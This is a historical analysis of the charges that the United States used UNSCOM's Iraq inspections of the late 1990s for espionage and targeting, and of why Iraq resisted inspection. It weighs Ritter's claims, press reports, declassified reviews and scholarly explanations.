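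Ritter is also the only source for a story about an Australian who operated the equipment. By his account, Washington insisted that the operator be a foreigner with an American security clearance, and Ritter had to ask Australia for a specialist, who reached Baghdad in July 1998. A few weeks later the specialist took Ritter aside and told him that he was handling a very high volume of data and that nobody had told him whether any of it was useful. He said that, in his experience, this was a massive intelligence collection operation and did not match what UNSCOM was supposed to be doing. Vest and Madsen asked a former senior American intelligence official, who found it plausible that Australians had done such work for the United States. The official was giving an opinion about how the allies' services cooperate, which does not corroborate the conversation.

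#### What Butler knew

Ritter said Butler approved the takeover. Butler said it was "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans. Yet US officials said he was one of the two people at UNSCOM who received the extracts. He could hardly have read them without realising that the United States was intercepting Iraqi communications.

The two positions may be closer than they sound. The administration maintained that it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Butler could have seen the boxes as help from a member state, like the U-2, and still sincerely denied giving anything away or spying for anyone. If so, he knew about the monitoring but not how much it collected, and he had accepted an arrangement in which he could not find out.

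It is not quite certain when the monitoring stopped. In early January, Lippman and Gellman saw indications that it was continuing after the inspectors had left. *Time* reported on 18 January that departing UN staff had carried the devices out in their baggage in December so the Iraqis would never find them. *Time*'s version is later and more specific, but it came from American officials, who would have had an obvious motive to discourage a search if any devices were still in place.

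### The camera relays

UNSCOM's monitoring cameras originally ran on batteries and recorded on tape, so someone had to visit each site regularly to change the batteries and collect the tapes. UNSCOM wanted to watch the pictures live. The United States offered to build a chain of radio relays to carry them to the commission's headquarters in Baghdad, and installed it in 1996.

According to the *Post*'s report of 2 March 1999, which Gellman later explained to Frontline, the technicians who installed the relays were covert operatives. They hid antennas in the equipment, and these could pick up the microwave transmissions that linked Iraqi army commanders with units in the field. The relays sent UNSCOM its pictures as promised while the United States listened to the Iraqi military. Most of what it learned was unrelated to banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, citing the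 same *Post* report, added that at least two other technicians whom the US government had lent to run the camera system worked for the CIA.

Springer identified two differences from the monitoring that officials had already admitted: UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the United States designed them to gather information outside the commission's mandate. The argument about shared frequencies does not explain this monitoring. Nobody claimed that ordinary infantry and armoured units were hiding the weapons, so intercepting their commanders was not a by-product of the weapons search.

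Such technicians would not have been hard to place, since UNSCOM did not ask which agency its borrowed experts came from and, as Crossette reported, had no way to check them.

The *Post* cited US government employees and documents. The officials' account is more credible because it reflected badly on their own government and included specific technical details, but they spoke anonymously, so none of them has to defend it. The *Post*'s sourcing does not depend on Ritter, so Frontline was misleading when it introduced the relays as "one of Ritter's stories".

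The White House did not deny the report. Its spokesman, David Leavy, said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM in breaking Iraq's concealment, but he refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had known what the United States was doing. His statement is hard to reconcile with a tap on army communications. Two months earlier, US officials had given an assurance that no American on the inspection teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. That assurance was false if the *Post* was right about the technicians.

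I think the story is probably true in outline, but the US government did not admit the most damaging of the three charges.

Annan, Butler and Ekéus all said they had known nothing about the operation. Ekéus told Frontline in April that the people who ordered it had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler was more guarded and said that if it had happened, it was wrong. Neither Ekéus nor Butler offered evidence of his own.

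Ritter told Frontline that he once came across activity he suspected somebody was carrying out for the United States, and took his concerns to Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, as the senior American. By Ritter's account, Duelfer replied that he could not talk about it and advised him to "stop digging, son", because he was getting into national security and might end up in trouble with the FBI. Ritter did not say what the activity was, and he is the only source for the conversation. If it took place as he described, Duelfer at least guessed that his own government was doing something he could not discuss with a colleague.

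### How the operations became public

The *Post* had most of the story by the autumn of 1998. Its reporters had spent months assembling it from UN and US officials, but the newspaper agreed not to publish details of sources and methods after the administration said publishing them would damage national security. Reporters' inquiries also reached Kofi Annan, who asked Butler about the allegations. Butler categorically denied them.

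On 6 January 1999, the *Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security services. The *Post* relied partly on people close to Annan, who said that Annan had "convincing evidence". Annan rejected this the same day. "We have only rumours," his spokesman said in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). He added that Annan had no access to classified American intelligence and no operational oversight of UNSCOM, which answered to the Security Council.

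Butler told reporters that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody or facilitated spying. The American denials were narrower. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, denied only that Washington and UNSCOM's staff had ever gathered intelligence together "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this did not rule out that an operation meant to find weapons had also produced information useful to Washington. Other officials acknowledged that day that the United States had received such information as a by-product. Some told Lynch privately that Washington had used it to track Saddam Hussein's movements.

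Joe Lockhart, the president's press secretary, would neither confirm nor deny anything about intelligence, but he volunteered in the White House's *Press Briefing by Joe Lockhart* (1999) that UNSCOM alone decided what to do with the information and support it received from member states. This may have been literally correct, but it left out that Washington decided how much of the intercepted material UNSCOM received.

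At about this time, US officials also admitted that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams for three years, but denied that the United States had directed the commission's intelligence work, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, January 6, 1999* (1999), a daily chronology compiled from the press.

On 7 January 1999, the *Wall Street Journal* described the 1998 device. Annan's spokesman, Fred Eckhard, said the newspaper reports tended to lend the allegations "more credence", though nobody had proved them. When reporters asked whether the UN would investigate, he replied, "The United Nations is not Scotland Yard" (United Nations, *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General*, 1999). The UN had no professional means of investigating what its members' intelligence services did, and Annan had to take Butler's denials at face value.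 The Security Council did have authority over UNSCOM, but the United States held a veto there.

On **8 January**, the *Post* published the officials' confirmation of the scanners and the boxes. To rebut the charge that the United States had misused UNSCOM to bring down Saddam Hussein, the officials disclosed many of the details that the administration had asked the newspaper to withhold. Until the day before, officials had denied using intelligence gathered in connection with UNSCOM for American purposes. They now conceded that Washington had kept some of it for itself. An Iraqi ambassador said the reports proved that Iraq's grievances were justified, according to The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*.

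On **23 February**, the *New York Times* obtained proofs of Ritter's book, *Endgame*. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) reported the book's claim that the CIA had been helping to plan and staff inspections since the spring of 1992. Ritter wrote that the man he called Moe Dobbs had supplied people to drive vehicles, organise logistics and run communications, and that the team for one inspection in June 1996 included nine of the CIA's paramilitary operatives.

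American officials had already acknowledged that the CIA assisted UNSCOM and provided specialists for its teams. Ritter is the source for the early date, the number nine and the paramilitary background, and Shenon noted that Ritter did not document all of his conclusions. The CIA and UNSCOM had no immediate comment. At the UN's daily press briefing that day, Annan's deputy spokesman told reporters to ask UNSCOM.

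Some of Ritter's former colleagues disputed his account. Kay told Frontline he did not believe events had happened the way Ritter described. But Kay had left the inspections years before the boxes arrived, so his doubts are better evidence about Ritter's judgement than about what happened in 1998.

On **2 March**, the *Post* disclosed the camera relays. Annan said that he had no direct knowledge of American spying in Iraq, and that he would have preferred everyone working under the UN's name to concentrate on disarmament. Butler took questions the next day at the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute in New York. In January he had been certain that nothing improper had happened, but now he asked, "Did someone piggyback on us for their own purposes?" and answered, "I don't know", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-UK Air Attacks Against Iraq Continue as UN Reviews Policy*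 (1999).

The public did not remember the January admissions for long. In August 2002, when the United States was considering war, the *New York Times* wrote that the UN had replaced UNSCOM after Saddam Hussein "accused" it of being an American spy operation. FAIR, an American press-monitoring group, pointed out that the *Times* had reported the spying as fact three years earlier.

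## Was information from the inspections used against Iraq's government?

The greatest danger of the inspections for Iraq's government was that the United States would use them to attack or overthrow it. Critics say it did so twice, in a coup that failed in June 1996 and in Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of 16 to 19 December 1998. The evidence that the inspections were used this way is much better for the bombing than for the coup.

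### The failed coup of June 1996

There was a plot to overthrow Saddam Hussein in a coup. In June 1991, two months after the Security Council created UNSCOM, President Bush secretly authorised the CIA to create the conditions for Saddam's removal, according to The Nation's *Saddam the Phoenix*, a 1999 review of a book by the journalists Andrew and Patrick Cockburn. The US government preferred a military coup to a popular uprising because it expected a coup would be easier to control. It backed the Iraqi National Accord, an exile group of former army officers and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

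Dilip Hiro, a writer on the Middle East, traces the plan to Muhammad Abdullah al-Shahwani, a retired Iraqi general who ran an import-export business in Jordan. Al-Shahwani had three sons who were officers in the Republican Guard, and he approached the Accord's leader, Iyad Alawi, in the autumn of 1994. The Independent reported that President Clinton agreed in January 1996 to pay $6 million towards the group's operations in Jordan, and that Saudi Arabia and other Arab states paid a similar sum. A hostile paper from the House Republican Policy Committee also dated Clinton's secret order to early 1996, and said that Iraq discovered the CIA's infiltration of the Republican Guard that June.

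The plotters were careless, and Alawi talked about the coup in Amman. Another opponent of Saddam told The Independent that the Accord was reputed to contain double agents. The arrests began in late June. The newspaper reported that up to 80 officers were killed, while the Accord said about 120, according to an August 1996 news report on ReliefWeb.

In a *Guardian* article of September 2005, which the American political blog Daily Kos quoted at length, Ritter wrote that the CIA planned this coup around an UNSCOM inspection. The inspection would set off a crisis, giving the United States a pretext to attack the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam. With the Guard out of action, al-Shahwani's people would carry out the coup. But Iraqi intelligence had obtained one of the plotters' satellite communications sets, and Ritter wrote that it learned from this that the CIA had timed the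 coup for an inspection in early June. On 26 June, by his account, Iraqi officers used a captured set to call the CIA's station in Amman and say that they had discovered the plot.

Ritter knew nothing about the plot at the time. In an interview with Vogel (2005), *Scott Ritter Tells the Complete Story Why We're in Iraq*, he said he began to hear of it in July and worked out the connection afterwards. Twelve people from a CIA special operations unit had handled logistics and communications on his June team, and he never saw them again. The CIA had also told the inspectors to stay away from certain facilities. Ritter saw evidence that the Iraqi government was purging the unit the CIA had recruited for the coup, and he concluded that the facilities belonged to that unit.

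All of this has more ordinary explanations. Specialists on loan for one mission go home when it ends, and an intelligence service with agents in a barracks would want to keep inspectors out of it even if the service was not using the inspection. Ritter described no contact between the CIA people on his team and the plotters. He also gave the number of CIA people as nine in his 1999 book and twelve in 2005. By 2005 he had spoken to Iraqi intelligence officers, who may have been his source for what Iraq learned from the captured set and who had an interest in presenting Iraq's obstruction as self-defence.

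The United States did not attack Iraq in June 1996. Instead, UNSCOM and Iraq agreed that month on the special procedures for sensitive sites. A plan to use the inspection may have collapsed because Iraq had already uncovered it, or there may never have been such a plan.

The best support from anyone other than Ritter comes from Ekéus. According to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he said there had been attempts to provoke crises that could "form the basis for direct military action". The report does not date these attempts or connect them with the coup.

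The CIA's warning to stay away from certain sites would matter even if nobody planned to use the inspection as a trigger. If Ritter remembered it correctly, an American agency was deciding where a UN team could look, and its reason had nothing to do with disarmament.

### The targets of Operation Desert Fox

The official aim of the bombing was to "degrade" Iraq's ability to make banned weapons and "diminish" the threat to its neighbours. A month later William Arkin, an independent defence analyst, described the military's target list in a *Washington Post* article, *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999). He had studied the list and been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning.

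| Category | Targets | Hit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 | None named |
| Command and control | 20 | 18 | Palaces, Baath Party and intelligence headquarters, state radio and television |
| "WMD security" | 18 | 18 | Headquarters and barracks of the SSO and the Special Republican Guard |
| Weapons industry | 12 | 12 | Missile research plants, a biological research centre |
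| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | Corps and division headquarters |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 | Helicopter bases |
| Economic | 1 | 1 | An oil distribution point near Basra |
| **Total** | **100** | **87** | |

Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as part of the regime and only 13 as connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles, though the table published with his article lists 12 weapons sites. His figure of 49 seems to include some Republican Guard headquarters and helicopter bases. Command and "WMD security" sites alone total 38, still about three times the number of weapons sites.

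The imbalance does not by itself prove that the bombing was meant to bring Saddam down. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, insisted on bombing only sites the military had identified with high certainty, and the planners could not locate any chemical or biological weapons that precisely. If the Iraq Survey Group was right, there were no stockpiles to find. The label "WMD security" also had some basis, because the SSO had run the concealment of weapons work.

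Other targets, including Saddam's sleeping quarters near Baghdad's airport, his chief of staff's office and the secret police archives, are harder to explain in this way. In the 1991 war the coalition had hit only two installations connected with protecting Saddam, but in 1998 such places made up a fifth of the target list. A senior official said the intended message to Saddam was "We've penetrated your security, we're inside your brain."

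Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled on particular buildings to prepare for its inspections "became the basis for the targeting folders" that pilots and missile crews used. He did not say which of his sources told him this.

American and British forces bombed the missile plants on the list, which Iraq had opened to UNSCOM's monitors. The commission had kept cameras on all of these plants and had catalogued machines there that Iraq could not replace. The plants belonged to Iraq's lawful short-range missile industry, though American intelligence believed Iraq was using that industry as cover for work on longer-range missiles.

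#### Ritter's barracks and Butler's reply

Ritter based his argument on one site, a Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit, Saddam's home region. He told Frontline that American military briefers had shown a photograph of it. The bombs had hit the two spots where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Ritter said nobody had known about the barracks until his team discovered it, so the information could only have come from his team.

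Butler strongly doubted it. He pointed out that the United States had "a vast array of information", and said he would be surprised if the Pentagon relied on any single source for something as serious as targeting. He admitted he did not know and thought Ritter didn't either.

Ritter could not have known everything that American satellites and defectors had revealed about Tikrit, so his claim to be the only source is weak. But Butler's reply addresses only that claim. A professional staff combining many sources would presumably have included the inspectors' findings, which were often the most detailed available.

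Washington already had much of this material from the authorised debriefings in Bahrain and the U-2 flights. The command that ran Desert Fox had supported those flights, according to an extract from Zinni's memoir *Battle Ready* published by the Center for American Progress. Zinni had coordinated that support with Ekéus before he took over the command. His staff very likely used what they had learned from UNSCOM when they chose targets in the same country.

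Arkin's account is more useful as support because he was not an ally of Ritter. In 2005 he criticised Ritter's dealings with Israeli intelligence. Ritter responded in Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story of the Intelligence Conspiracy* (2005) by accusing Arkin of selective quotation.

#### Did the intercepts help to target Saddam?

Seymour Hersh wrote in the *New Yorker* in April 1999 that once American technicians controlled the interception of Iraqi communications, they concentrated on Saddam and found that he regularly met his mistresses at two houses, one near Tikrit and the other in a Baghdad suburb. According to Hersh, cruise missiles destroyed both houses in December 1998. Hamre copied the passage to the discussion list on Iraqi sanctions.

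If Hersh was right, the United States tried to kill a head of state with information from equipment that had entered Iraq under UNSCOM's cover. But the destruction of the houses does not show how the United States chose them. Saddam's quarters near the airport, for instance, had already been a target in 1991, before UNSCOM existed.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that, three weeks after the bombing, US officials said the intelligence Washington had kept for itself from the intercepts was of "scant value" in its campaign against the Iraqi government. The officials were answering a charge of misconduct, so they had a motive to play down its value. They also didn't deny that the intercepts had been used against the government. Saddam survived, so officials could honestly have called the intercepts nearly worthless even if someone had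 used them to aim missiles at him. The statement also didn't cover the photographs, building plans and reports that inspectors had produced.

Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said after the strikes that the United States had "formidable intelligence capabilities" in Iraq "with or without UNSCOM". His remark supports Butler's point about other sources but doesn't show which sources the planners used.

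### What Ekéus said in 2002

In July 2002, as the United States was considering an invasion, Ekéus told Swedish radio that the Americans had wanted to know how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam was. BBC News quoted him as saying that Saddam's movements "could be of interest if one were to target him personally". He said these matters were clearly outside UNSCOM's mandate, and that the United States and others had at first cared only about disarmament.

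US officials had called such information a by-product of the weapons search, but Ekéus now said the Americans had actively sought it.

He also said the United States had pressed UNSCOM to call off tough searches when Washington no longer wanted a confrontation. He said Russia and other Council members had tried to manipulate UNSCOM too, but that outside attempts to pressure him had failed.

A newspaper version of the interview went further. Iraq sent the UN a translation with a letter from its foreign minister (Aldouri and Sabri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). In the translation, Ekéus said that the Americans had placed two people in UNSCOM as experts. He said he did not know which agency they came from, but that "they chose them carefully". He did not believe the Americans had achieved their goal.

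The foreign minister's letter left out that doubt. It said the spying had helped the United States target Iraqi factories, schools, laboratories and health centres, but offered no evidence. It also demanded a UN investigation and claimed a right to compensation.

The translation came from a government with an obvious interest in the matter, but it agrees with the BBC's report about what the Americans were looking for. Ekéus was in a good position to know what they had asked of him. However, he left UNSCOM in mid-1997, so he could not say from experience how the targets of December 1998 were chosen.

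### Why Iraq did not need proof

It is well established that the United States backed a plot against Saddam in 1996 and that the CIA supplied specialists to UNSCOM's teams. The US government also received detailed information about the forces protecting Saddam and later bombed those forces. The planners of Desert Fox probably used some of what the inspectors had found. There is no proof that the CIA used the June 1996 inspection to launch the coup, or that intercepts guided missiles to places where Saddam might be sleeping.

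Iraq had to decide whom to let into which buildings without knowing any of this for certain. It could search inspectors' hotel rooms and bug their cars, as Ritter says it did, but it could not track what happened to their reports in Washington. The danger remained even if the inspectors were honest, because a building plan that helps them find a hidden archive also shows a pilot where the commander sleeps. Iraq might not learn that someone had misused the plan until it was attacked with missiles.

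Iraq's leaders also stood to lose far more by letting inspectors in than by turning them away. Turning them away from a building might prolong the embargo or bring threats of bombing, but letting them in might help somebody kill Saddam, which was the worst outcome the leaders could face. Even if they thought an attack unlikely, they had reason to keep inspectors away from his guards. After the summer of 1996, they also had good reason to think that the United States would use information from the inspections against him if it could.

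Ritter told Democracy Now! that Iraq did everything the inspectors asked in 98 per cent of inspections, but that it objected when inspectors came close to presidential security. He did not say how he arrived at the figure. Iraq's behaviour would fit a government that feared for its leader's life, but also one that had its leader's bodyguards hide its weapons documents.

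## Was spying the reason Iraq resisted inspection?

When Iraq turned inspectors away, UNSCOM had no reliable way to tell whether Iraq was protecting its leader or its weapons. Scholars have had better evidence since the 2003 invasion, when American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his ministers. Scholars and officials have since offered several explanations for Iraq's conduct, and only one treats fear of spying as a main cause.

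### What Iraq blocked between 1996 and 1998

Iraq cooperated more after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, but according to the Washington Institute, an American policy institute, Iraq began stonewalling again in February 1996. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that in June Iraq denied inspection teams access to sites the commission was investigating as part of the "concealment mechanism", its name for Iraq's system for hiding banned items. On 12 June the Security Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access, but Iraq turned away another team the next day.

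Ekéus arrived in Baghdad on 19 June and within four days had agreed with Tariq Aziz on special procedures for sensitive sites. UNSCOM said these took account of Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". The United States and other allies complained that the procedures were in effect a concession. They were, and by agreeing to them Ekéus also accepted that Iraq might have reasons other than hidden weapons for keeping people out of a building. That month, Iraq began arresting officers involved in the CIA-backed coup plot.

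The disputes continued under the new rules. In November 1996 Iraq stopped UNSCOM from taking the remains of missile engines abroad for analysis, and did not allow it until February 1997. In June 1997 Iraq interfered with the commission's helicopters, endangering the crews, and again kept inspectors out of several sites. The Security Council responded by suspending its regular reviews of the sanctions.

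The obstruction got worse in September 1997. On the 13th, an Iraqi officer aboard an UNSCOM helicopter manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside a sensitive site, where Iraq was supposed to have stopped all movement. According to UNSCOM, inspectors waiting to enter another site four days later filmed Iraqis carrying off files, burning documents and dumping cans of ash into a river. On the 25th, inspectors at a food laboratory seized SSO papers about bacteria and chemicals. ABC17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts* adds that Iraq kept the inspectors out of the SSO's headquarters.

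Around this time Iraq also barred inspectors from three places because they were "presidential sites". By December it was telling Butler that all "presidential and sovereign" sites were off limits. Butler reported that Iraq had never mentioned such a category to the commission or the Council before.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq banned Americans from the inspections. The next day the Washington Institute complained in *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997) that the Security Council had been meeting Iraq's challenges with "diminishing vigor". On 13 November Iraq ordered the Americans on UNSCOM's staff to leave immediately, and Butler temporarily withdrew most of his other staff. Russia negotiated a settlement a week later, and the inspectors returned, including the Americans.

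The dispute resumed less than two months later, on 13 January 1998, when Iraq withdrew its cooperation on the first day of an inspection by a team under Scott Ritter. UNSCOM told the Council that Iraq had objected to the team having too many Americans and Britons. According to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998), Iraq also called Ritter a spy, which the Americans denied. Later that month Aziz told Butler that Iraq would not open eight presidential sites.

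With the United States threatening force, Kofi Annan sent surveyors to map the eight presidential sites and then went to Baghdad. In the memorandum he signed with Aziz on 23 February, Iraq again promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". In return, UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's concerns about its security, sovereignty and dignity. A special group under a separate commissioner, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, would enter the presidential sites under special procedures. The United Nations reported that spring that the Security Council had endorsed the deal on 2 March.

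On 5 August 1998, Iraq's parliament endorsed another break with the inspectors in a session that Saddam chaired. Iraq announced that it "completely suspends its cooperation" with UNSCOM "within its current set-up" and with the IAEA, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. It wanted the embargo lifted and UNSCOM reorganised. On 31 October it stopped all of UNSCOM's inspections. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Military Strikes Narrowly Averted, Iraq-UN Crisis Remains Unresolved* (1998) describes how Iraq reversed both decisions in mid-November, when the United States and Britain had already set the first air strikes in motion. The two countries still bombed Iraq a month later.

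### Four explanations

Gregory Koblentz, an American political scientist, argues that Saddam resisted inspection to protect the organisations that kept him alive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) sets out his evidence and builds on it. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors had to look inside them to be sure Iraq was hiding none. But Saddam lived there, and anyone who walked through would learn something about how his guards protected him. The Special Security Organisation (SSO) posed the same problem, because inspectors had to question Saddam's bodyguards to find out whether it had stopped hiding weapons. On this view, Iraq had no weapons left to protect and obstructed the inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow its government.

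Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, attributes Iraq's resistance mainly to sanctions. He argues that a threat works only if the target believes it can escape punishment by complying, and that governments often destroy this belief while trying to make their threats convincing. He calls this the "assurance dilemma". Iraq had several reasons to doubt that compliance would end sanctions. France and Russia were willing to ease them in stages, but the United States could veto any relief. The Americans also wanted Saddam gone, and no declaration about missiles could satisfy that demand. Each time Iraq admitted to a past programme, it gave its opponents a new reason to distrust it. Saddam repeatedly told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If sanctions were going to continue either way, he had little reason to accept inspectors.

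Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, starts from a similar bind, in which Iraq was unlikely to get sanctions lifted by revealing more and could not get them lifted by continuing to deny. She adds that Saddam could not simply order his government to be honest, because his officials had their own interests and fears and he could not see everything they did. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem. An official who revealed something new, even with permission, risked angering an unpredictable dictator. The Belfer Center's announcement of her Harvard seminar, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, says that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

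According to the fourth explanation, which was popular soon after the invasion, Saddam had got rid of his weapons but kept the inspectors from confirming it because he wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to think he might still have them. Scholars sometimes call this "deterrence by doubt".

These accounts are compatible. Pauly presents his as an extension of Braut-Hegghammer's, and he agrees that by the later 1990s UNSCOM was asking for access to Saddam's personal security apparatus. The accounts differ over what the UN could reasonably have done. On Koblentz's account, inspectors needed a way to check the SSO without exposing Saddam to his enemies, whereas on Pauly's, even perfectly discreet inspectors would have failed without a believable promise to lift the embargo.

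### Which sites were involved?

If Saddam was protecting his guards, Iraq should have turned inspectors away from palaces and security offices and let them into ordinary factories. Iraq mostly did this. Coe and Vaynman, citing Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, SSO premises and similar places, and that access to these sites was also the hardest issue to settle in negotiations.

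Iraq's conduct counts against the idea that it resisted inspection to deter its neighbours by keeping them in doubt about its weapons. A government that wanted to be suspected of making germ weapons could have barred inspectors from a vaccine plant. Iraq instead let UNSCOM put cameras in its dual-use factories and insisted in public that it had disarmed. One could argue that its neighbours would discount the denials and notice the refusals to admit inspectors, but Iraq would have been running a serious risk for a subtle effect.

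The list of blocked sites is much less useful for telling whether Iraq was afraid for Saddam's safety or hiding weapons. The SSO had both guarded Saddam and hidden weapons, so Iraq would have blocked much the same buildings for either reason. The papers from the food laboratory, for example, included notes on bacteria and chemicals. Such notes in a secret service's files might come from a hidden germ-weapons programme, but bodyguards who check a president's meals for poison would keep them too.

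Nobody later found the weapons, which supports the view that Iraq resisted inspection because it feared spying. Iraq could still have been hiding papers that contradicted its declarations. It did destroy documents in front of UNSCOM's cameras that September, but nobody has established what they were.

Koblentz's explanation does not cover everything Iraq did, either. The missile engines had nothing to do with Saddam's bodyguards, and UNSCOM wanted to analyse them to check Iraq's account of its missile programme. In August 1998 Iraq also suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which inspected nuclear work. A government worried only about its leader's safety could have closed the palaces and kept cooperating with the nuclear inspectors.

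### What Saddam and his advisers said in private

The recordings are valuable evidence because Saddam and his ministers were talking among themselves. But his advisers had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear, and he may have kept some plans to himself.

In the earliest recording Pauly quotes on inspections, from August 1991, Saddam told his advisers that when an enemy has decided to hurt them, some people wrongly think they can lessen the harm by behaving in a certain way. He said he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had not received "even a piece of bread" for it. Pauly thinks Saddam meant the weapons Iraq had just destroyed in secret. If so, Saddam was hiding the destruction from the people who could have rewarded him for it.

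Saddam was still complaining in early 1995, when Aziz briefed him on a new set of questions about missiles. He said that if the inspectors closed a file and then looked for a way to reopen it, it had never been closed. That May, three months before Kamel defected, Saddam's advisers debated how much to admit about germ weapons. Aziz wanted to acknowledge the past programme because the gap in Iraq's story was embarrassing Russia and France, which might otherwise argue for lifting sanctions. Kamel asked, "is it better for us to announce it or stay secretive?", and advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. Iraq followed this advice in its partial admission that July.

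The ministers in this exchange were calculating how much guilt Iraq could admit without losing its friends on the Council, not worrying about spies. Pauly finds that Iraq behaved the same way throughout the record, admitting what it thought the inspectors already knew and little else.

Kamel also told the meeting that some of the teams doing undeclared nuclear work were "not known to anyone". That supports Braut-Hegghammer, because a government cannot fully declare work that its own leaders have lost track of. In her Oxford talk, she used new Iraqi sources to describe disagreements inside the state over what to disclose and what to deny. Kamel's defection exposed the confusion when Saddam's security services had to compile a report on which programmes Kamel knew about and which of those Iraq had already declared.

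By the winter of 1995–96, Saddam's ministers had largely given up on sanctions relief. Vice-President Taha Ma'ruf said that lifting the oil embargo under paragraph 22 had become a political matter rather than a technical or legal one, and that the inspectors kept coming back "no matter how much we offer and cooperate". Another vice-president thought the American elections ruled out lifting the embargo. Some in these discussions suspected the inspectors were prolonging their work to keep their high UN salaries.

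The ministers were partly right about Washington. Lee Feinstein, then a senior State Department official, recalled that Congress "would have leapt down our throats" if the administration had drastically loosened the sanctions. Ekéus said afterwards that UNSCOM's strategy could work only if the Council could credibly remove sanctions once Iraq had disarmed, and that this was politically impossible for the American leadership. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, publicly rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, although Resolution 687 had promised to end the ban on Iraqi oil on those terms.

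The tapes also support Koblentz's explanation. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request could endanger the regime's internal security. So his ministers were worried about what inspectors might learn, and they also no longer expected to gain anything by letting them in.

Deterrence by doubt does worst on this test. In a meeting that Pauly places a week before the final break in 1998, Saddam said he was afraid his comrades might think Iraq still had hidden chemical weapons and missiles. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them. If he was bluffing Iran, he was not telling his inner circle how to keep up the bluff. His need to reassure them also suggests that senior Iraqis knew little about their own country's weapons.

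The best evidence for deterrence by doubt dates from after the war. In captivity in June 2004, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had been more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He may well have meant it, but he was talking about his refusal to let inspectors return after 1998, so we can infer little from his statement about why Iraq had closed particular buildings two years earlier. Pauly looked for new evidence of the bluff and found none.

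### The CIA's review of its own mistake

In 2004 the CIA began a series of studies that examined, among other things, how Iraq had understood and reacted to the inspections. The National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, requested one of these studies in 2006 and waited six years for it, according to Time. Pauly quotes from the studies at length.

The reviewers concluded that Iraq had at first expected the inspections and sanctions to end quickly. When it secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, it also got rid of records that could later have proved the destruction. UNSCOM's aggressiveness then surprised Iraq. The CIA's findings about the first four years fit well with Pauly's account that Iraq wanted to be rid of sanctions without confessing.

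The reviewers called Kamel's defection the "key turning point". They concluded that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean while saving face with the documents on his chicken farm, which it had passed off as his private hoard. They also found that captured papers and interviews supported the idea that "major concealment operations ended in 1995". If this is right, Ritter's teams began hunting for the concealment system in earnest just as Iraq was shutting down most of it.

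Soon after receiving a large store of documents, the inspectors asked to see military facilities and palaces. According to the CIA, Iraqi leaders took this as proof that the Americans were using Iraq's weapons as a pretext for regime change, and it strengthened their belief that the inspections would never lead to an end to sanctions.

The review supports a mixture of Koblentz's and Pauly's explanations. According to the CIA, Iraq's belief that it would never get a clean bill of health was "one factor" in the August 1998 decision to break with the inspectors. Pauly goes further and argues that the best explanation is that Iraq had no hope of sanctions relief. His reading is plausible, but the CIA did not rank the factors.

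This source calls for caution, because Iraqi officials in American custody had a motive to say that they had stopped hiding things, and the CIA had a motive to blame its own error on Iraq's behaviour. Time summed up the agency's position as "Saddam used to lie about possessing WMD, so we believed he still was", and compared it to a schoolchild's excuse for missing homework. Still, the central finding was that the CIA had spent years treating Iraq's most honest disclosure as another trick. That was embarrassing to the agency, which had no obvious reason to invent it.

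### How obstruction came to look like guilt

Senior American officials generally took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman note that some intelligence analysts pointed out at the time that Iraq might also be worried about the regime's security, but this did not change the official view. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had almost no direct evidence and expected little, because they knew Iraq was good at concealment. They could have reached the same conclusion in this way about a country that was not pursuing any.

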